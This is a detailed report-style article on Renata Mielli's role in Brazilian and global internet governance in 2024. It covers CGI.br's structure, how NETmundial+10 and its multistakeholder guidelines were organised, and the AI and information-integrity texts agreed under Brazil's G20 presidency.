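# Renata Mielli and Global Digital Governance in 2024: NETmundial+10, the G20 and the UN Global Digital Compact

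## Mielli's two offices and the forums she worked in

Renata Mielli, a Brazilian journalist, has coordinated the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) since March 2023. CGI.br sets guidelines for the country's ".br" web addresses and recommends internet policy. Government, business, civil society and the scientific and technical community hold seats on it. In 2024 Mielli was also special adviser to Luciana Santos, Brazil's minister of science, technology and innovation.

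Three international processes on digital policy overlapped in 2024, and Brazil hosted two of them. CGI.br held NETmundial+10, a meeting on how the world should govern the internet, in São Paulo in April. Brazil also presided over the G20, the group of major economies. At the United Nations, member states were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence. All three belong to the field of internet governance, which covers the technical standards, shared rules and public policies that govern how the internet runs. The field began with questions such as who assigns domain names, and now also covers surveillance, online platforms and AI.

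### From media campaigns to a government seat

Mielli earned a degree in social communication from Faculdade Cásper Líbero in 2003, according to NIC.br's official biography, *Renata Mielli*. ICEGOV's biography, also titled *Renata Mielli*, lists the subjects she covered as a reporter: health, access to medicines, work, education and communication.

Before 2023 she worked mostly in the movement for media democratisation, which campaigns for a wider range of voices in Brazilian broadcasting and the press. She helped found the Barão de Itararé Alternative Media Studies Center and coordinated it from 2010 to 2023. From 2016 to 2020 she was also general coordinator of the National Forum for the Democratization of Communication (FNDC), a coalition of campaigning groups. In that post Mielli launched a campaign in the newspaper *Brasil de Fato* to defend EBC, the federal public broadcaster, from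 a government she called illegitimate and accused of planning to dismantle it. The campaign asked organisations to take their stories to the public stations and Brazilians to tune in.

She also worked on internet policy during this time. From 2016 to 2023 she belonged to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of civil-society and academic organisations that campaigns for digital rights. She also sat on two of CGI.br's thematic chambers, which bring outside organisations into its debates but have no decision-making power.

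Her seat on the committee came from the government. The Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação's *Portaria Interministerial nº 6.894, de 28 de março de 2023* (2023), an ordinance that three ministers signed, made her the science ministry's representative in place of José Gustavo Sampaio Gontijo. Three days later she attended her first meeting as coordinator. According to the minutes (CGI.br, 2023), she said that Santos had invited her, that her roots were in social movements, and that she had accepted only because she thought it strategic for Brazil to strengthen governance by all sectors. She had never been a councillor for civil society. Colleagues welcomed her as the first woman in the post, and one, Marcos Dantas, believed she was also the first coordinator from outside a technical field.

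Mielli has kept both her science ministry seat and her post as coordinator. CGI.br (2026) listed her for the ministry at its meeting of 19 June 2026. Jeronymo (2026) quoted her as coordinator in *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil*, a news agency report of 4 December. By then she had a doctorate in communication sciences.

### How CGI.br is made up and how it decides

Three ministers could make Mielli coordinator because of the committee's founding rules. The federal government created CGI.br in 1995 and at first appointed every member. The present structure dates from the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003), a presidential decree that gives the science ministry both a seat and the job of coordinating. Whoever represents the ministry therefore leads the committee, without a vote of the other members. The decree sets out 21 seats:

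| Members | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ministries and agencies | 8 | The federal government |
| State science secretaries | 1 | Their national forum |
| Internet expert | 1 | The science ministry |
| Business | 4 | Business associations, one seat for each of four segments |
| Third sector (civil society) | 4 | Civil-society organisations |
| Scientific and technological community | 3 | Scientific and technological organisations |

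Published counts of the government's share differ. CGI.br's website lists nine federal government seats, but one of them belongs to the state secretaries. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), in a guide to the committee's elections, counts ten government seats by including the internet expert. The eleven members elected by business, civil society and scientists are a majority on either count, but by only one seat if the government has ten. Elected members serve three-year terms, and no member is paid.

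CGI.br works by consensus, so simple majorities matter less than this arithmetic suggests. At the meeting of 23 February 2024, Mielli read out each proposal and the committee adopted it when nobody objected. CGI.br (2024) wrote the practice into a resolution on 26 July 2024, three months after NETmundial+10. Under the resolution, a decision must at least follow the position expressed by the majority of each sector. A sector that takes no position cannot hold up a decision, but one that is explicitly unanimous can have an item taken off the agenda. A text backed by all the government members, the expert and three of the four business members would have 13 of the 21 votes, but it would still fail if three of the four civil-society members opposed it.

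This rule gives more support than the seat numbers do to the internet policy writer Komaitis's claim, in *O golpe silencioso contra a internet no Brasil*, that each sector has an equal voice on the committee. It also limits what a coordinator from the government can do. Mielli chairs the meetings, steers the agenda and, with the secretariat, decides which councillors travel to international events, but she cannot carry a decision on government votes alone. Gontijo's parting advice to her in 2023 was to listen to the councillors, since the solutions usually came from them. He added that there had at times been a wish to control the committee too much, and that friction between the sectors produced a good average.

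CGI.br's executive arm is the Brazilian Network Information Center (NIC.br), a non-profit that, by its own account, has carried out CGI.br's decisions since December 2005. NIC.br registers .br domain names, manages the income from those registrations, allocates internet addresses, responds to security incidents and produces the country's statistics on internet use. According to NIC.br's *Who we are*, its administrative board has three government and four non-government members, and Mielli presides over it for the term from May 2025 to May 2027.

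The foreign ministry, Itamaraty, matters a great deal to international talks but has no seat in the legal composition of CGI.br, although the committee always invites it. Luciano Mazza, its representative in 2023 and 2024, took part in the discussions as a guest. Mielli led the committee, which could speak for itself abroad, and represented another ministry on it, but neither office made her Brazil's negotiator at the United Nations.

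### Multistakeholder and multilateral processes

CGI.br works through a permanent multistakeholder process, in which governments, companies, civil society, technical experts and academics all help shape decisions. In a multilateral process, states negotiate and decide, whether or not they consult anyone else. Companies and campaigners could submit views on the Global Digital Compact, for example, but only UN member states could adopt it.

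People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In a paper on CGI.br, Anastacio cites the scholar William Drake's point that "multistakeholder" has no single definition. CGI.br's website lists "multilateralism" among the committee's principles, while its 2024 press releases list "multistakeholderism" instead.

The dispute over which kind of process should have authority goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Tunis text gave governments, the private sector and civil society each a part in internet governance "in their respective roles", but reserved authority over internet-related public policy for states. Nobody settled where technical coordination ends and public policy begins, and many questions involve both. For example, a rule on how networks may treat traffic is an engineering matter that also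 affects competition and free expression.

Those who favour the multilateral route argue that only states can make binding law, and that a small country has the same vote as a large one in a UN body. They also argue that open meetings favour whoever can afford to attend and let companies help write the rules that will bind them. The point about cost is fair, since most participants in NETmundial+10 had to pay for their own travel and accommodation, according to CGI.br's announcement opening registration, *NETmundial+10* (2024), although people could also take part online.

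Defenders of the multistakeholder approach reply that private companies and technical bodies run most of the network, so rules made without them may not work, and that governments acting alone may censor or spy. They also cite Brazil's reduction in spam. By the Coalizão's account, about 90% of the email sent in Brazil in 2009 was spam, and the foreign press called the country the king of spam. By 2015 Brazil had fallen to 25th in the spam ranking, after a CGI.br commission brought together the telecommunications regulator, the justice ministry, companies and NGOs. The Coalizão is not a neutral source, since it backs candidates in CGI.br's elections, but no ministry could have solved this problem by decree.

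The two routes can also influence each other. In 2009 CGI.br agreed on ten principles for the internet, including that networks should not favour or block traffic for commercial or political reasons. The principles were not binding, but they helped shape the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out online rights and duties in Brazil. Congress made the principles enforceable by passing that law.

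In the interview with Jeronymo, Mielli called for a comprehensive law on digital platforms and for mechanisms that would let the state appoint a regulator to enforce it. She wanted all sectors to take part in drafting the rules.

In June 2025 the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes an open internet, supported CGI.br and NIC.br in an open letter to Brazil's lawmakers and regulators, *Protect and Promote Collaborative Internet Governance in Brazil* (2025). Komaitis reports that policymakers, engineers and civil-society leaders in Brazil told him they thought the country's collaborative governance model was under threat.

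### The forums of 2024

The first NETmundial met in São Paulo in April 2014. President Dilma Rousseff commissioned it in response to the mass surveillance of online communications that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed in 2013. Participants from all sectors agreed on principles for internet governance and a roadmap for its future, neither of them binding. Rousseff announced the Marco Civil at the meeting, and the World Economic Forum's *Navigating the future of digital governance* (2024) lists it among the meeting's milestones.

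NETmundial was a single event, whereas the standing forum for such discussions is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the Tunis summit asked the UN to set up and which first met in 2006. The forum holds an annual meeting open to anyone and makes no binding decisions. In 2024 its mandate was still temporary, so its future depended on WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit. That review ended in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent. CGI.br was already preparing for the review in February 2024, when its members discussed contributing to an early UN consultation. Mielli pressed for a contribution because the consultation would come before the debate on renewing the IGF.

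The Global Digital Compact grew out of a 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, in which member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for proposals on common challenges. His 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, suggested a compact on digital matters, to be ready for a Summit of the Future. For supporters of the IGF, the risk was that a new agreement among states could duplicate the forum or draw authority away from it.

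The G20 is multilateral too, though much smaller. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. One country presides each year and sets the agenda, and Brazil's turn ran from December 2023 to November 2024. Officials negotiate texts in working groups, ministers adopt them, and the leaders meet at a year-end summit. The Digital Economy Working Group deals with connectivity, digital government, online information and AI. Brazil divided these subjects among its ministries. The communications ministry, for example, took charge of connectivity.

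Mielli's two offices came closest to conflict over a G20 side event planned by SECOM, the presidency's communications secretariat. SECOM had scheduled it for 1 May, the day after NETmundial+10 closed, in the same hotel, because foreign guests would already be in São Paulo. Percival Henriques, a civil-society councillor, objected, according to the minutes of 23 February 2024 (CGI.br, 2024). He feared that people would associate the two meetings and that NETmundial+10 would lose its balance between sectors, because the G20 "is government". Henrique Faulhaber, from the business side, agreed that the public must see a clear distinction. The secretariat promised different badges and visual design.

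Mielli answered that they were two separate events and that she said so whenever anyone asked. She reminded the councillors that Rousseff had commissioned the 2014 meeting, while NETmundial+10 was CGI.br's initiative alone, and the sectors did not need to wait for the government's approval to join. She still wanted some government support for it. She planned to ask Santos for a supporting video and suggested that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva might close NETmundial+10 and open the G20 activity in a single political act. Some outsiders were waiting for a signal from the Brazilian government. One was ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names. Mazza found its hesitation odd because it is so closely identified with the multistakeholder model.

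The main dates of the three processes, from the first talks on NETmundial+10 to the close of the G20 year, run as follows:

| Date | Event | Convenor |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2023 | Preparatory talks for NETmundial+10 | CGI.br |
| 29–30 April 2024 | NETmundial+10, São Paulo | CGI.br |
| 1 May 2024 | G20 side event on information integrity, São Paulo | SECOM |
| 13 September 2024 | Meeting of G20 digital economy ministers, Maceió | Brazil's G20 presidency |
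| 22–23 September 2024 | Summit of the Future, New York, where states adopt the Global Digital Compact | United Nations |
| 18–19 November 2024 | G20 leaders' summit, Rio de Janeiro | Brazil's G20 presidency |

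## How NETmundial+10 was organised and what it agreed

NETmundial+10 had no presidential commission behind it, so CGI.br had about six months to win over its own partners. According to CGI.br's minutes, Percival Henriques told his fellow councillors on 23 February 2024, nine weeks before the opening, that the meeting's purpose was still unclear, even to CGI.br. Hartmut Glaser, the committee's executive secretary, replied that an invited group had already decided that the meeting would deal with the multistakeholder model itself and would not oppose the Global Digital Compact or WSIS+20.

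### The High-Level Executive Committee

CGI.br gave an international High-Level Executive Committee, chaired by Mielli, the job of designing the consultation and negotiating the text. Slides from NETmundial+10 (2024), which staff showed to CGI.br's councillors in May, list five co-chairs, 26 other members and five advisers. Of the 26 members, academia, civil society, business and the technical community had five each, governments had four and UN bodies had two. These members included four CGI.br councillors, one for each non-governmental sector.

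The committee was more balanced by sector than by region. Excluding the advisers, 13 of its 32 members came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three came from Africa.

ICANN, which had hesitated in February, joined in early March. Mielli (2024) recorded its formal entry in *Relatório de Viagem*, her report on a trip to ICANN's meeting in Puerto Rico. Enough committee members were in Puerto Rico to meet in person, which she thought brought the group closer together.

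The organisers tried to keep the Brazilian government in the background. On 12 April, according to the minutes published by CGI.br (2024), one councillor suggested inviting the governor of São Paulo to the opening, and another asked about the communications minister. Glaser answered that politicians would make the opening look like a government event. Luciano Mazza, the foreign ministry's representative, also wanted a light opening that nobody could mistake for a government platform. Luciana Santos, Mielli's minister, still spoke, alongside people from ICANN, UNESCO, business, civil society and the German and US governments.

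### The consultation

In CGI.br's *NETmundial+10 announces program and opens online consultation* (2024), a press release of 26 March, Mielli said the main issue was finding good mechanisms to put multistakeholder governance into practice at global, regional and local levels. The consultation questionnaire followed that aim, with 16 statements to rate on a five-point scale, two questions about 12 draft guidelines, and ten open questions with a limit of 2,500 characters per answer.

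According to the final report of NETmundial+10 (2024), the consultation ran from 1 to 15 April and drew 154 valid contributions. Civil society sent 62, academia 30, business 27, the technical community 21, governments 10 and intergovernmental organisations 4. On 12 April, Mielli had told the councillors that the consultation had already closed, with 155 contributions.

CGI.br's consultants then split the written answers into single ideas and recorded each one separately, with a code for the respondent, the question and the idea's position in the answer. They sorted most of the 2,766 records into proposals, comments and examples. The committee used the records in drafting.

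Bertrand de La Chapelle, one of the advisers, presented the consultation results on the first day of the meeting. Digital Watch's *Results from the consultation and the NETmundial+10 draft outcome document* (2024) contains a machine-made transcript of his talk. He said that almost 90% of respondents considered the 2014 process principles still relevant and almost 80% saw a strengthened IGF as the preferred place to coordinate digital governance. Respondents were divided on whether outsiders had gained better access to multilateral talks since 2014. He admitted that the consultation had been shorter than the organisers had hoped.

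These percentages come from people who chose to answer a long questionnaire about multistakeholder governance. De La Chapelle told the audience that many people outside the room did not share their belief in this kind of governance. Only 14 contributions came from governments and intergovernmental organisations, which would have to carry out any recommendation on multilateral talks.

### Two days in São Paulo

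The committee published a draft on 25 April, four days before the meeting. Carter (2024), a committee member from Australia's domain registry, announced it on an ICANN mailing list and expected the text to be final by the afternoon of Tuesday 30 April or shortly after.

Digital Watch's *Opening remarks* (2024), another machine-made transcript, records Mielli's opening speech. She reported participants from 79 countries and argued that no single actor, however powerful, could build a digital world that secured everyone's rights. She asked the meeting to consider how multistakeholder principles could strengthen decisions by states and international bodies, and she wanted those decisions to respect the sovereignty of countries and the self-determination of peoples. Supporters of multilateral processes usually make the point about sovereignty, so Mielli was not presenting multilateral and multistakeholder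 processes as rivals.

Participants went through the draft in three working sessions. Each sector had its own microphone, and moderators called on the sectors in turn, alternating between the room and online participants. Speakers had two minutes each, and one participant called these short interventions sterile. Note-takers listed the points made, removed names and organisations, and passed the lists to the committee.

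Each section of the text had two "pen holders". They had already served as moderators or rapporteurs in the session on that section, so they had heard the comments they needed to incorporate. In Digital Watch's *Closing plenary* (2024), a transcript of the last session, Mielli said that the pen holders prepared a new version, which the committee then discussed late into the night and through the second day. A moderator in Digital Watch's *NETmundial+10 follow-up and the implementation of outcomes* remarked that the session was discussing how to implement a text that others were still negotiating.

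Published attendance figures differ. The final report gives 422 people on site, and the slides add 219 online participants, for a total of 641. The adopted statement says "more than 700" took part in person and online. The draft of 25 April, written before the meeting began, said "more than 800", and the committee still read out that number at the closing plenary. The total of 641 is the safest figure because it is the only one broken down by sector.

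### How 12 options became 13 guidelines

The core of the statement is the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, 13 guidelines and 12 process steps that turn the 2014 principles into advice for anyone running a consultation or negotiation. The first guideline shows how the committee worked from the questionnaire to the final text.

The 154 respondents to the questionnaire ranked 12 possible guidelines by importance. A first place earned 12 points, a second place 11, and so on down to one. "Empower stakeholders", meaning that organisers should give people the information, resources and skills to take part, came top with 1,232 points, an average of fifth place. Capacity-building came last with 814, an average between seventh and eighth place.

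This narrow range shows that respondents disagreed about how to rank the 12. De La Chapelle took it to mean that they found all 12 about equally important, but a forced ranking cannot show that, because the scores add up to the same total whether people value every option or none.

In a second question, respondents could name up to three options that current processes were failing to put into practice. "Empower stakeholders" again came first, named by 62 of the 154 respondents. The slides mistakenly put these failings under the heading "Importance", and de La Chapelle presented them as respondents' three favourite guidelines.

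Empowerment became guideline 1 in the draft that NETmundial+10 (2024) published on 25 April. The committee had added a request for transparency that makes policy processes easy to understand and act on. In the second working session, several participants raised inequalities of power between countries and between sectors, and the rapporteur concluded that multistakeholder mechanisms should find a way to solve them. Under the weaker final guideline, organisers should "be mindful of power asymmetries" and help people take part "effectively, meaningfully and sustainably".

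The other options went through the same stages. The committee numbered them in the draft exactly as respondents had ranked them. It added two more, on cooperation with other forums and on practical results, which made 14. After the working sessions it merged the draft guideline on equal footing and mutual respect with the one on fair treatment, leaving 13:

| Final guideline | Subject | Importance rank in the consultation | Respondents who named it as poorly implemented |
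|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power asymmetries; information, resources and skills | 1 | 62 |
| 2 | Informed discussion | 2 | 41 |
| 3 | Equal footing, respect and fair treatment | 3 and 8 | 23 and 20 |
| 4 | Rule of law and human rights | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | Language and access | 5 | 49 |
| 6 | Shared responsibility and accountability | 6 | 26 |
| 7 | Ability to adapt | 7 | 36 |
| 8 | Ways to resolve conflicts | 9 | 36 |
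| 9 | Action across borders and sectors | 10 | 44 |
| 10 | Long-term effects | 11 | 38 |
| 11 | Capacity development | 12 | 42 |
| 12 | Cooperation with other forums | Added in the draft | – |
| 13 | Practical outcomes | Added in the draft | – |

The numbering therefore follows the vote on importance and does not reflect reports of poor implementation. Capacity development is near the bottom of the list, although 42 respondents said it was poorly implemented, the fourth-highest count.

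The working sessions also changed the substance of some guidelines. Guideline 5 gained a clause on linguistic diversity after participants asked for translation and multilingual participation. The draft of guideline 6 had mentioned only governments' responsibility for human rights, and the committee added companies' responsibility.

### The 12 process steps

The process steps set out the order in which to run a multistakeholder process. In the first two steps, which come before any discussion, organisers should define the issue and then identify everyone the decision could affect. Steps 3 to 6 cover participation. Organisers should involve people throughout, give them full information, make sure marginalised groups can take part, and help the different sides talk to each other.

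Steps 7 to 10 cover drafting and deciding. Organisers write a draft, consult the wider community on it, revise it, and publish how they treated the comments and why. All the relevant parties then work out the decision together. In step 10, the result goes back to the wider community, which should have some way to react if the outcome goes against its interests. The last two steps cover putting the decision into effect, holding people to their commitments, and adapting the process if circumstances change.

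For example, a ministry that puts a bill online for comment and then publishes its final version has completed only part of this sequence. It would also have to explain which comments it rejected and why, and let the people affected help make the decision.

NETmundial+10 itself had trouble with step 10. The programme allowed one hour for the closing plenary, which the committee used to read out the final version paragraph by paragraph. People outside the committee had little time to react to changes it had made overnight and during the day.

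### What the text covers and what force it has

The draft used several terms for its subject, including "governance of the digital world", "governance of the digital realm" and "digital governance". Speakers in the first working session repeatedly asked whether these meant the same as internet governance, and the rapporteur suggested using fewer terms. The adopted statement (NETmundial+10, 2024) mostly uses "Internet governance and digital policy processes", although "digital governance" still appears in places.

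The new wording is narrower. Internet governance has had an agreed UN definition since 2005, and established forums deal with it. "Governance of the digital world" could suggest a single system of rules for everything from domain names to AI. "Digital policy processes" includes the newer subjects without implying that one system should cover them all. Demi Getschko, the head of NIC.br, had made a similar distinction at the opening, when he compared the internet to soil and its applications to what grows there, and he wanted to keep the internet whole.

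The statement mentions artificial intelligence only once, as an example of a new technology that brings opportunities and challenges, and not in any of the guidelines or process steps. Some respondents had asked for principles on AI, but the committee had agreed from the start to discuss only how decisions are made. De La Chapelle explained that it was looking for consensus on how to handle digital issues, not on the issues themselves.

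Florian Martin-Bariteau, of the University of Ottawa, challenged that separation in a panel that Mielli moderated, according to Digital Watch's *Global challenges for the governance of the digital world* (2024). He argued that people design a conversation differently depending on its content, and he wanted the statement to set out the need for discussion based on human rights. The final text contains more on human rights than the draft. It calls for managing new technologies in accordance with international human rights law, whereas the draft said only that they should be "properly managed".

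The statement's first sentence invites the worldwide community to adopt the guidelines, but they are not binding on any government, company or UN body. The participants proposed the IGF as "caretaker" of the guidelines and hoped that it would apply them to its own work. They also left several tasks for later discussion there, including ways to measure whether a process follows the guidelines. Some speakers in São Paulo had wanted such measures in the text. Without them, critics have no agreed way to test an organiser's claim to follow the guidelines. The statement also contains requests to the UN about the IGF, the Global Digital Compact and WSIS+20.

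### Mielli's assessment and her colleagues' criticisms

On 17 May 2024, CGI.br's councillors reviewed NETmundial+10. According to CGI.br's minutes (2024), Mielli thought they had underestimated the work and should have considered postponing the meeting. She also thought they should have hired extra staff at the outset, because too much fell on two employees, Vinicius W. O. Santos and Everton Rodrigues. Santos agreed that there had been too few staff but considered the lack of time more serious. Glaser reported that the meeting had cost less than planned.

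Mielli also thought that other councillors could have done more to involve their sectors. On 12 April, Nivaldo Cleto had asked for faster updates, and Marcos Ferrari had wanted councillors to know more about the programme and be more involved. Mielli had replied that three working groups, several meetings a week and different time zones made the process hard for anyone to follow.

Mielli assessed the meeting's political results positively. She said it had raised CGI.br's profile in Brazil and abroad and had made the committee re-examine its ideas about multistakeholder and multilateral decisions. She expected this to have deep consequences inside CGI.br.

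Rafael Evangelista, who represents the scientific community on CGI.br and sat on the High-Level Executive Committee, was less satisfied. He called the final document good but thought it could have been better. He had expected members to build a text together, but they had arrived with firm positions. He also thought the open answers had less influence than the other parts of the consultation. The numbering of the guidelines follows the ranking question exactly, which gives this view some support. The open answers may still have shaped other parts of the text, since De La Chapelle had called them one of its core bases.

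Mielli accepted that the committee had been difficult but thought clashes were natural in such a body. She found it unacceptable, however, that one representative had threatened to leave the process to get their way. The minutes do not identify the representative or their sector, and they contain no reply from Mielli on the open answers.

The sharpest disagreement was about the overlap with the G20. SECOM had planned its side event for 1 May, but councillors spoke of G20 activity that overlapped with the second day of NETmundial+10. Mielli believed the link with the G20 had brought in foreign participants who would not have come for NETmundial+10 alone. Henriques disagreed, saying this view overlooked the interest in the meeting itself. Bia Barbosa, a civil-society councillor who also served on the High-Level Executive Committee, said the overlap was bad for Brazilian civil society and emptied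 the second day.

Mielli conceded that the overlap had done some harm but thought the benefits were greater. She said speakers in the G20 sessions had referred to NETmundial+10 several times. The attendance figures cannot settle the dispute because they are totals for the whole meeting and do not show who left on the second day or why people had travelled to São Paulo.

Barbosa also regretted President Lula's absence, because she wanted the government to treat the subject as a priority. Mielli answered that the organisers of both events had tried to bring him but that political circumstances had prevented it. She added that they could have invited more ministers, but that the councillors had feared upsetting the balance between sectors.

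Barbosa did praise the text. Several organisations had told her they recognised their contributions in it, although they had some criticisms. She worried that it might not be put into practice, and recalled a proposal from the follow-up session that the IGF, as a continuing process, should track the agenda. Glaser said some participants had promised to promote the guidelines abroad.

The councillors approved two steps that Mielli proposed. CGI.br would name councillors to speak about the results when invited, and it would send the statement to the UN secretary-general, the IGF, ICANN, Brazilian ministries and others working on digital policy. It would also send the statement to the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, although the deadline for contributions had passed.

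## AI and information integrity in Brazil's G20 presidency

Mielli chaired the committee that wrote the NETmundial+10 statement, but she had a smaller role in the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, where several Brazilian officials each handled a subject. G20 Brasil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of...* (2024), an article on the presidency's website, lists their roles. Ambassador Luciano Mazza of the foreign ministry coordinated the group. João Brant, SECOM's secretary for digital policy, led on information integrity. Luana Roncaratti of the management ministry spoke on digital government, and Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry spoke on connectivity. Mielli spoke for the science ministry on AI.

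Brazil began preparing about a year before its G20 presidency, involved more than 50 people from over 15 organisations, and held 13 coordination meetings. Marcelo Martinez, a Brazilian diplomat, described this effort at a session with South African officials, which is recorded in Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025).

### From Brasília to Maceió

The group held its first meetings in Brasília, at the offices of Serpro, the federal government's IT company, and announced initial results on 1 February 2024. In Serpro's *Grupo de economia digital do G20 apresenta os primeiros resultados*, Cavalcanti said that the G20 mattered to Brazil, even though it makes no binding rules, because an idea it has accepted stands a better chance in any other multilateral forum. Mielli said that Brazil wanted to reduce inequality in the production of AI, which she described as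 concentrated in a few companies, not just a few countries.

Information integrity was the riskier subject because the G20 had never discussed it, and Martinez recalled that Brazil feared other members would reject it as outside the group's mandate. Brant made an economic case for it in G20 Brasil's *Civil society document advocates technological innovations for social transformations* (2024), arguing that confidence in the digital economy depends on the integrity of information. The ministers later titled their chapter on the subject "Integrity of information online and trust in the digital economy".

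SECOM made its public case at the side event in São Paulo on 1 May, whose timing had annoyed some of CGI.br's councillors. Paulo Pimenta, SECOM's minister, put attendance at 550 people from 50 countries. In his speech (Pimenta, 2024), he linked disinformation to Covid-19 deaths, to attacks that drove women out of politics, and to the invasion of government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. He blamed the platforms' business model for spreading lies and hate speech, and named the European Union and the United Kingdom as references for regulation.

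Pimenta also announced a global initiative for information integrity on climate change, which Brazil would run with the UN and UNESCO. It would gather evidence on how disinformation affects climate policy and propose remedies before COP30, the UN climate conference Brazil was to host in November 2025. He assigned Brazil's part to SECOM and the environment and foreign ministries, so Mielli's ministry was not responsible for it.

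The speakers included the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and senior officials from UNESCO and the UN. *In the G20, Brazil lists "information integrity" as a principle* (2024), a column in the Brazilian investigative news outlet Agência Pública, took the proposal seriously but criticized the event as too optimistic. The columnist wrote that the event had ignored the many Brazilians who equate platform regulation with censorship and the more than one hundred members of the lower house who encourage them to. Pimenta had in fact argued that fighting disinformation strengthens free expression because it protects minorities' right to speak. His argument answers the objection in principle but does not include a plan for persuading the people who hold it.

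The group's next talks were scheduled for 11 to 13 June in São Luís, in north-eastern Brazil. Think tanks also held an AI summit there that month, which NIC.br's web technology centre, Ceweb.br, helped organise.

Negotiators finished the text at a last technical meeting in Maceió from 9 to 11 September, and ministers adopted it on the 13th. Mielli told reporters that countries including China and the United States had raised disagreements, but she declined to give details. ABC News carried her remarks in the Associated Press article *G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation and set AI guidelines*, which describes her as Brazil's AI negotiator. The text dealt with the responsibilities of platforms, and the talks took place soon after a Supreme Court justice had banned the social network X in Brazil, following a long dispute over its reluctance to block some users.

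### What ministers agreed on online information

Paragraphs 12 to 16 of the Maceió declaration (G20, 2024) deal with information integrity. Ministers defined it as the result of an information ecosystem that gives people "reliable, diverse, accurate information and knowledge" when they need it.

The definition had changed since May, when Agência Pública reported it as the "accuracy, consistency and reliability of information". Ministers dropped consistency and added diversity. They also made integrity a feature of the whole information ecosystem, so it depends on whether people can find good information from varied sources. The September wording gives an official less support than the May wording for condemning a single post as inconsistent.

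The ministers also settled for weaker wording. According to the column, Brazil wanted consensus that every state has a duty to ensure information integrity, but under paragraph 14 countries "may promote" it through different approaches, depending on their circumstances.

On platforms, ministers emphasised the need for "transparency and responsibility in line with relevant policies and applicable legal frameworks". The reference to existing policies and laws means that governments without platform rules did not promise to write any, though those with strict rules can cite the sentence in support of them. Pimenta had blamed the companies' business model, but ministers mentioned "a variety of economic incentives".

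Annex 3 gives more detailed examples of measures from which governments can choose. They include media literacy, support for public broadcasting and journalism, and access for independent researchers to data from platforms and AI systems. Companies could also publish their own assessments of how their products affect human rights. The annex allows for state regulation, self-regulation by companies, or a mixture of the two.

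Paragraph 15 covers AI systems that personalise, moderate or generate content. Ministers agreed that these should be "ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, with human oversight". "Auditable" means that someone can examine a system afterwards to find out how it worked. Ministers also thought labels showing where content came from might help users recognise AI-generated material.

The Associated Press reported the call for human oversight as a guideline for developing AI in general. The ministers applied it only to AI in information ecosystems, in the chapter that Brant led. The seven paragraphs on AI after that chapter do not contain the words "auditable" or "human oversight".

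### What ministers agreed on AI

Paragraphs 17 to 23 treat AI mainly as a development issue. Ministers reaffirmed the G20's existing AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and committed to policies that are "risk-based and human-centric" and "innovation-friendly". Their main concern was that AI could widen inequality between and within countries.

In paragraph 20 they recognised the disparities in countries' "conditions, possibilities and capacities". They added that AI systems should seek to reflect different languages, societies, racial groups and regions, and should use representative data to avoid reinforcing discrimination. The UK government's copy, G20 (2024), omits this paragraph, and its numbering jumps from 19 to 21.

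In paragraph 21, ministers called for cooperation on training, joint research and technology sharing to reduce these disparities, so that developing countries can help develop AI as well as use it. They stressed technical expertise, data and "compute resources", meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. They also saw potential in open-source systems, whose code others can inspect and adapt. For example, a university that cannot afford to train a large model could adapt an open one to a local language. Ministers attached no funding, target or deadline to these proposals.

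Annex 4 supports the concern about unequal capacity, but its evidence is limited. It reports large differences between countries in AI publications, citations and patents, but it also reports that few G20 countries have detailed strategies for measuring what they spend on AI research.

The declaration also mentions several products of the Brazilian presidency, and the verbs show how far the other members supported each one:

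| Item | How the declaration refers to it | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Information integrity measures (annex 3) | Ministers "encourage" countries to act "as per" the annex | Agreed list of optional examples |
| Resources for AI (annex 4) | Ministers "welcome" it | Shared support for a paper whose recommendations come from the presidency |
| AI readiness toolkit | The presidency "presented" it | Brazilian product, made with UNESCO's support |
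| Report on AI in public services | "Introduced during the Brazilian presidency" | Reference material, not a joint position |
| Climate information-integrity initiative | The presidency "announced" it | Brazilian project with the UN, UNESCO and interested countries |

The toolkit is meant to assess a country's readiness and capacity for AI, but no minister promised to use it. Martinez said that the group's work had produced 11 documents, only one of which was "a G20 product", and he cited this as a sign of how hard it is to reach consensus there.

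### Mielli's argument and the question of technology transfer

In Maceió, two days before the ministers met, Mielli told G20 Brasil that only a few countries develop AI, although the whole world uses it. The group had therefore looked for ways to let each country develop technology that reflects its own culture, language, economy and ethnic make-up. She added that AI systems must be safe, reliable and ethical, so that they do not reproduce prejudice or deepen vulnerabilities.

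Countries can use a technology without building it themselves, as most do with aircraft, so Mielli's argument depends on the claim that AI reflects the society that made it. Even if that is true, a foreign company could correct much of the problem by training its systems on better data, and the request in paragraph 20 goes no further than that. Paragraph 21 is closer to her position because it concerns countries' ability to develop AI themselves.

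Her February remark about the concentration of AI in a few companies gives a stronger reason for wanting local capacity. If a handful of firms control the technology, they also decide which languages and needs are worth serving. The AI paragraphs in the agreed text describe gaps between and within countries but do not mention this concentration. Local development would not guarantee fair systems, which is presumably why she listed safety and non-discrimination as separate requirements.

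She returned to the Maceió text at CGI.br's meeting of 25 October, comparing it with the Global Digital Compact. According to the minutes (CGI.br, 2024), she said that Brazil's priorities in the working group had included technology transfer, "algo que quase não foi incluído no documento final do G20". She must have meant the Maceió declaration, because the G20 leaders did not meet until November. The Portuguese can mean that the declaration hardly included technology transfer, or that negotiators nearly left it out. The minutes summarise what councillors said, so the ambiguity may come from the note-taker.

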